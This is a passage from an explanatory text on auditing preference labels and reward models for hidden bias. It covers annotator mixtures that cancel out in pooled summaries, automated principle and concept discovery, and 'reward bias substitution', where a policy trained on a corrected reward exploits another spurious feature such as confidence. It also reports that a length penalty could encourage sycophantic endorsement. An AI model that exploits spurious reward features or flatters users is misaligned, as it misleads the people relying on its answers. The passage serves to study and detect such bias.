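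A group's preference can disappear from a pooled summary even if no other group has the opposite preference. Suppose that 11 groups contribute 250 pairs each, and that length differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 100 words. In one group, the chosen answers are on average 40 words longer than the rejected ones, and the other ten groups have no preference. The gap is 6.3 times its standard error within that group, but pooling all the groups shrinks it to 3.6 words, or 1.9 times its standard error, so a test at the usual 5% level would just miss it. If the other ten groups preferred answers that were 4 words shorter, the pooled gap would be exactly zero.

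Testing each group separately would find the 40-word gap easily. But with 11 tests at the 5% level, an unbiased judge would fail at least one 43% of the time. A permutation test can correct for this. After each shuffle, the program records the largest gap in any group, and the auditor compares the largest gap in the real log with those values.

Grouping the verdicts only works if the log contains something to group them by. If the log doesn't identify the annotators, and half of them always choose the longer answer while the other half always choose the shorter one, answers of every length win half their comparisons. The length histograms for winning and losing answers then both match the pool's, as they would if the judge picked at random. Asking two people to judge each pair doesn't help, because two randomly assigned annotators will agree half the time, just as they would if both picked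 at random. The auditor needs to know which verdicts came from the same person, since someone who picks the longer answer once will do so again.

### One person with two tastes, or two people with one each

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of an effect described earlier, in which pooled verdicts favour something that no individual annotator favours. One annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A model trained on their combined verdicts learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. The result would be different if a single annotator liked both iced and hot coffee.

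The calculation uses the Luce choice rule, which gives every option a weight. The probability of choosing A over B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry rule with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. The table gives invented weights for answers of three lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
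| Annotator 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| One person with the average taste | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |

The person with the average taste prefers a short answer to a medium one 68% of the time (0.405 / 0.595). Annotator 1 does so 81% of the time and Annotator 2 only 5%. If each of them judges half the pairs, the medium answer beats the short one 57% of the time and, by symmetry, beats the long one equally often. Medium answers win because each annotator prefers them to one extreme at odds of 19 to 1, but prefers the other extreme to them at only about 4 to 1.

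In a pool with equal numbers of the three lengths, medium answers make up 25% of the chosen group when one person judges and 36% when the two annotators do. A histogram shows this difference, but it can't distinguish the two annotators from one person who mildly prefers medium answers. It may also show no length preference at all, because every length would win almost exactly half its comparisons if the medium weight for each annotator were 0.09 instead of 0.19.

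Dumoulin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sentences and simulated annotators. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens, another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and a third on all sentences of fewer than 50. The third model supplied 32,768 pairs for two preference datasets. In the first, a single simulated annotator favoured sentences that were probable under an equal mixture of the short and long models. In the second, either the short or the long model, picked at random, judged each pair. The third model wrote mainly short and long sentences after training on the first dataset, but many medium-length ones after training on the second.

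The published win rates suggest that the third model's medium-length sentences weren't quite a compromise between the two annotators' preferences. Averaged over both annotators, short sentences beat medium ones 60% of the time, so the combined verdicts didn't favour medium lengths. The model could already write medium-length sentences, and the conflicting verdicts may have left that tendency unchanged.

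One annotator chose the short sentence almost every time, and the other chose the long one 95% of the time. In their combined verdicts, short sentences won 53% of the time, a preference an auditor might dismiss as negligible.

Auditing the reward model as well as its training labels can help. In the three-length example, a reward model that fits the mixed verdicts perfectly scores medium answers 0.29 higher than short or long ones. If the higher score always wins, medium answers win every comparison with other lengths, up from 57% in the labels. This makes the preference easy to see but doesn't reveal its cause. In the coffee example, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two annotators without knowing who gave which verdict, but the same method failed on the sentences.

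### Features nobody computed

A length histogram does not measure tone, politeness or political slant. An auditor can add measurements for these, but has to think of them first.

Some biases may not correspond to any feature a reader would notice. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference labels can pass a judge's bias on to the model trained on them even when the outputs look neutral. The study used one small open model, and the effect was uneven across the biases tested. If this happens more widely, a judge could be biased even when the summaries of readable features match.

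One way to find biases that people can describe is to have software search for the features. In constitutional AI, developers give a model a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the model judges outputs by it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from the verdicts to the principles. A language model reads pairs of outputs and their verdicts, then proposes principles that would explain the verdicts, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the principles that best match the recorded verdicts form the constitution.

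To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. For each principle, the table shows how often the answer that fitted it better won, among the pairs where it applied. PRISM is a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries.

| Principle: select the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
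|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| has a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| is overly general and vague | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| puts neutrality before information | too few pairs | 41% | 58% |

An auditor could have found the length preference by counting words, but would probably not have thought to measure neutrality. The neutrality preference also runs in opposite directions in the two datasets. The equally weighted average of the two figures is 49%, which would look like indifference.

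Findeis and colleagues also looked at two groups of PRISM annotators, born in different regions, whose opinions of certain models differed from the average. The principles for one group favoured concise answers, while those for the other often favoured more detail. These preferences would tend to cancel out in a pooled length histogram. The evidence is thin, however, because the first group's principles came from just 30 pairs, all won by the model Mistral 7B. Those principles may only describe how Mistral's answers differ from those of other models.

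Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a principle can match the verdicts without being the reason for them, and that several constitutions may fit equally well. A short list of principles also leaves a lot out. When they reversed the AlpacaEval labels so that a model couldn't predict them from its usual preferences, a model given the generated principles reproduced 61% of the held-out verdicts, compared with 34% without them. By default, their method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it can miss a strong preference on an uncommon topic. Because language models propose and test the principles, they may also miss a bias they share with the judge.

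### Features that predict but can't be read

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) search for features in the embeddings of the answers. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of features, here 32, and represents each difference using only a few of them. A language model describes each feature from the five pairs with its most extreme values, and a second model checks the description on 100 further pairs. Of the 32 features, 18 passed this check.

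Wedgwood and colleagues applied the method to 27,734 pairs judged by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, excluding prompts with objectively correct answers. They found differences between the judges and human voters that few auditors would have listed in advance. All three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while human voters tended to favour the opposite. The judges also gave more weight than people did to emotion and empathy, and less to personal growth and resilience.

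They also tested GPT-5.1 on legal and academic advice from Reddit. On legal questions, it preferred more cautious answers than Reddit users did and gave lower ratings to answers that pointed to external resources. These results need confirmation because GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit labels only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so either GPT-5.1's preferences were nearly opposite to those of Reddit users or some of the labels were reversed.

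The readable features also explain only a small part of the verdicts on the main dataset. A model using the 32 features was given one pair that the first answer won and one that it lost, and it ranked the two correctly 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wedgwood and colleagues reached 81% to 84% with features from a network trained directly on the verdicts, but those features were harder to understand, and at most six of the 32 had descriptions that passed the check.

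Part of the gap may arise because the network also received the prompt, while the autoencoder received only the difference between the answers. A judge might prefer lists in answers about recipes and dislike them in messages of condolence. These opposite preferences can cancel out when averaged over prompts, just as those of opposing annotators can.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

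Even a complete list of features describes only the audited outputs, and a trained policy may produce quite different ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines what happens when a developer removes one bias from a reward model and then trains a policy on the corrected scores. Training still rewards any other feature that raises the score, so the policy may shift from one bias to another.

The paper compares two policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. It classifies the result by whether true quality rises or falls and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about quality once the other features are known.

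| True quality | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | R0: successful mitigation | R0-cont: contaminated success |
| Stays the same | R3: no effect | R1: neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | R2: overcorrection | R1: harmful bias substitution |

A further label, R4, covers corrections whose outcome depends on which audit data the developer used to estimate them.

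A small example shows how substitution can happen. Measure length, confidence and accuracy in standard deviations from the starting model's averages, and let

score = length + 0.8 × confidence + 0.5 × accuracy.

True quality depends only on accuracy. Suppose the three features are normally distributed in the starting model's outputs, and training multiplies each output's probability by e^score (the idealised formula from earlier with β = 1). Each feature's new average is then the sum of the three weights, each multiplied by the correlation between its own feature and the one being averaged.

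Longer answers tend to hedge more, so let length have a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. Let its correlation with accuracy be 0.3, and let confidence and accuracy have a correlation of −0.2. Under the original score, the average confidence is

1 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.10.

The developer now removes length from the score, so the first term disappears and average confidence rises to 0.70. The reward for length had been lowering confidence because longer answers contained more hedging. Length falls from 0.67 to −0.33, as intended, but accuracy also falls, from 0.64 to 0.34.

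Removing length, which had a weight of 1, subtracts each feature's correlation with length from that feature's average. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model, as four versions of it show.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | R0 |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | R0-cont |
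| −0.6 | 0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | R1, harmful |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | R2 |

### Why the audit data can't separate these outcomes

An audit on a fixed benchmark gives the same result in all four cases, because the benchmark's answers and the reward model's scores don't change. If length is unrelated to confidence and accuracy in the benchmark, the answers chosen and rejected under the corrected score have identical length distributions. The length audit is then clean in all four cases, but in two of them the correction makes the policy less accurate.

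*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. For any fixed strength of training, there are four starting models that match on every possible score on the audit data, but whose trained policies end up in R0, R0-cont, R1 and R2. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited answer.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also assumes the audit data stay fixed while the starting model changes. An auditor who samples from the actual starting model can do better in principle, by weighting each output by e^(β × score) to estimate the trained policy's averages, but in practice these estimates quickly become imprecise as training raises the average score. If the scores are normally distributed and training raises their average by two standard deviations, 10,000 weighted outputs are only about as informative as 180 ordinary ones.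 At three standard deviations, they are about as informative as one, because a few outputs with very high scores carry nearly all the weight.

Comparing chosen and rejected outputs also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores, even when the starting model is fixed. Doubling every score doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so the chosen and rejected groups stay the same. But training depends on the size of the scores, and in the example above doubling them would double every shift in the averages. Corrections usually change the scale, so the paper recommends reporting it before and after a correction.

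A companion theorem shows that the outcome is no longer ambiguous if the auditor also has the outputs of both trained policies and can measure true quality and every relevant spurious feature in them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the averages that define the outcomes can be calculated from those outputs. The theorem is still useful because it specifies what data to collect. Measuring true quality is the hard part, and the result covers only the features on the auditor's list.

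These definitions also rely on averages, and the paper acknowledges that they can miss changes that leave an average unchanged. This is a serious gap for a band preference, which can narrow a policy's outputs without moving their average. Suppose length follows a standard normal distribution in the starting model, the score is −1.5 × length², and β is 1. Training then leaves the average length at zero but cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25.

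### Experiments with corrected rewards

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B with a public reward model and a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The researchers repeated the run four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam didn't change, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

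Under the paper's definitions, this is harmful bias substitution because confidence moved and accuracy fell. This doesn't show that pursuing confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and shorter answers may have given a small model too little intermediate reasoning to reach the correct answer.

The researchers also tested two published corrections on five reward models by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. One was the length calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, it lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction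 that had taken. The pooled correlation combines differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and these can cancel out. Selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the preference within prompts is the one that affects the output.

The calibration had mixed effects on quality. It lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others, and in one case it reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.6 percentage points. The other correction, developed partly by the same researchers, still improved results for four of the five reward models.

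In a separate test, the researchers looked for a link between response length and sycophancy. Eight language models responded to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Across 14,375 responses, those that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the researchers found no significant increase in the Llama experiment.

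The paper also reviews 30 published works on correcting preference biases and finds that none reports enough to establish R0. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 show it rising in a trained or selected policy but don't report what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 don't measure the effect on true quality in a policy. Some of these corrections may well have worked, but their published evidence can't rule out a shift to another bias.

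### Repeating the summaries after training

An auditor should therefore repeat the summaries on outputs from the trained policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests a short training run instead of a full one, or picking the highest-scoring of several answers, with at least two starting models from different families. It recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If the developer has corrected the judge, the auditor also needs outputs from selection or training with the uncorrected version, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of training in general.

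The most informative comparison is between the starting model's and the trained policy's answers to the same prompts. It should include each feature's variance and histogram as well as its mean.

Judging new pairs from the trained policy can also help, since its outputs may reach lengths or styles that the original pool lacked. But this test alone can give another misleadingly clean result. A policy trained on a band preference writes mostly inside the band, so the judge has little left to reject. In the example with a score of −1.5 × length², training cuts the typical score gap between two answers to a quarter of its original size, and verdicts under the Bradley-Terry rule move closer to chance. The chosen and rejected groups then look more alike because training on the judge's preference has already narrowed the pool.

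Picking the best of several answers also has a limited effect. With 16 samples and normally distributed scores, it raises the average score by only about 1.8 standard deviations, and it can only select answers that the starting model already writes. Longer training can go further, so a developer who relies on this shortcut should repeat the summaries on later versions of the policy.
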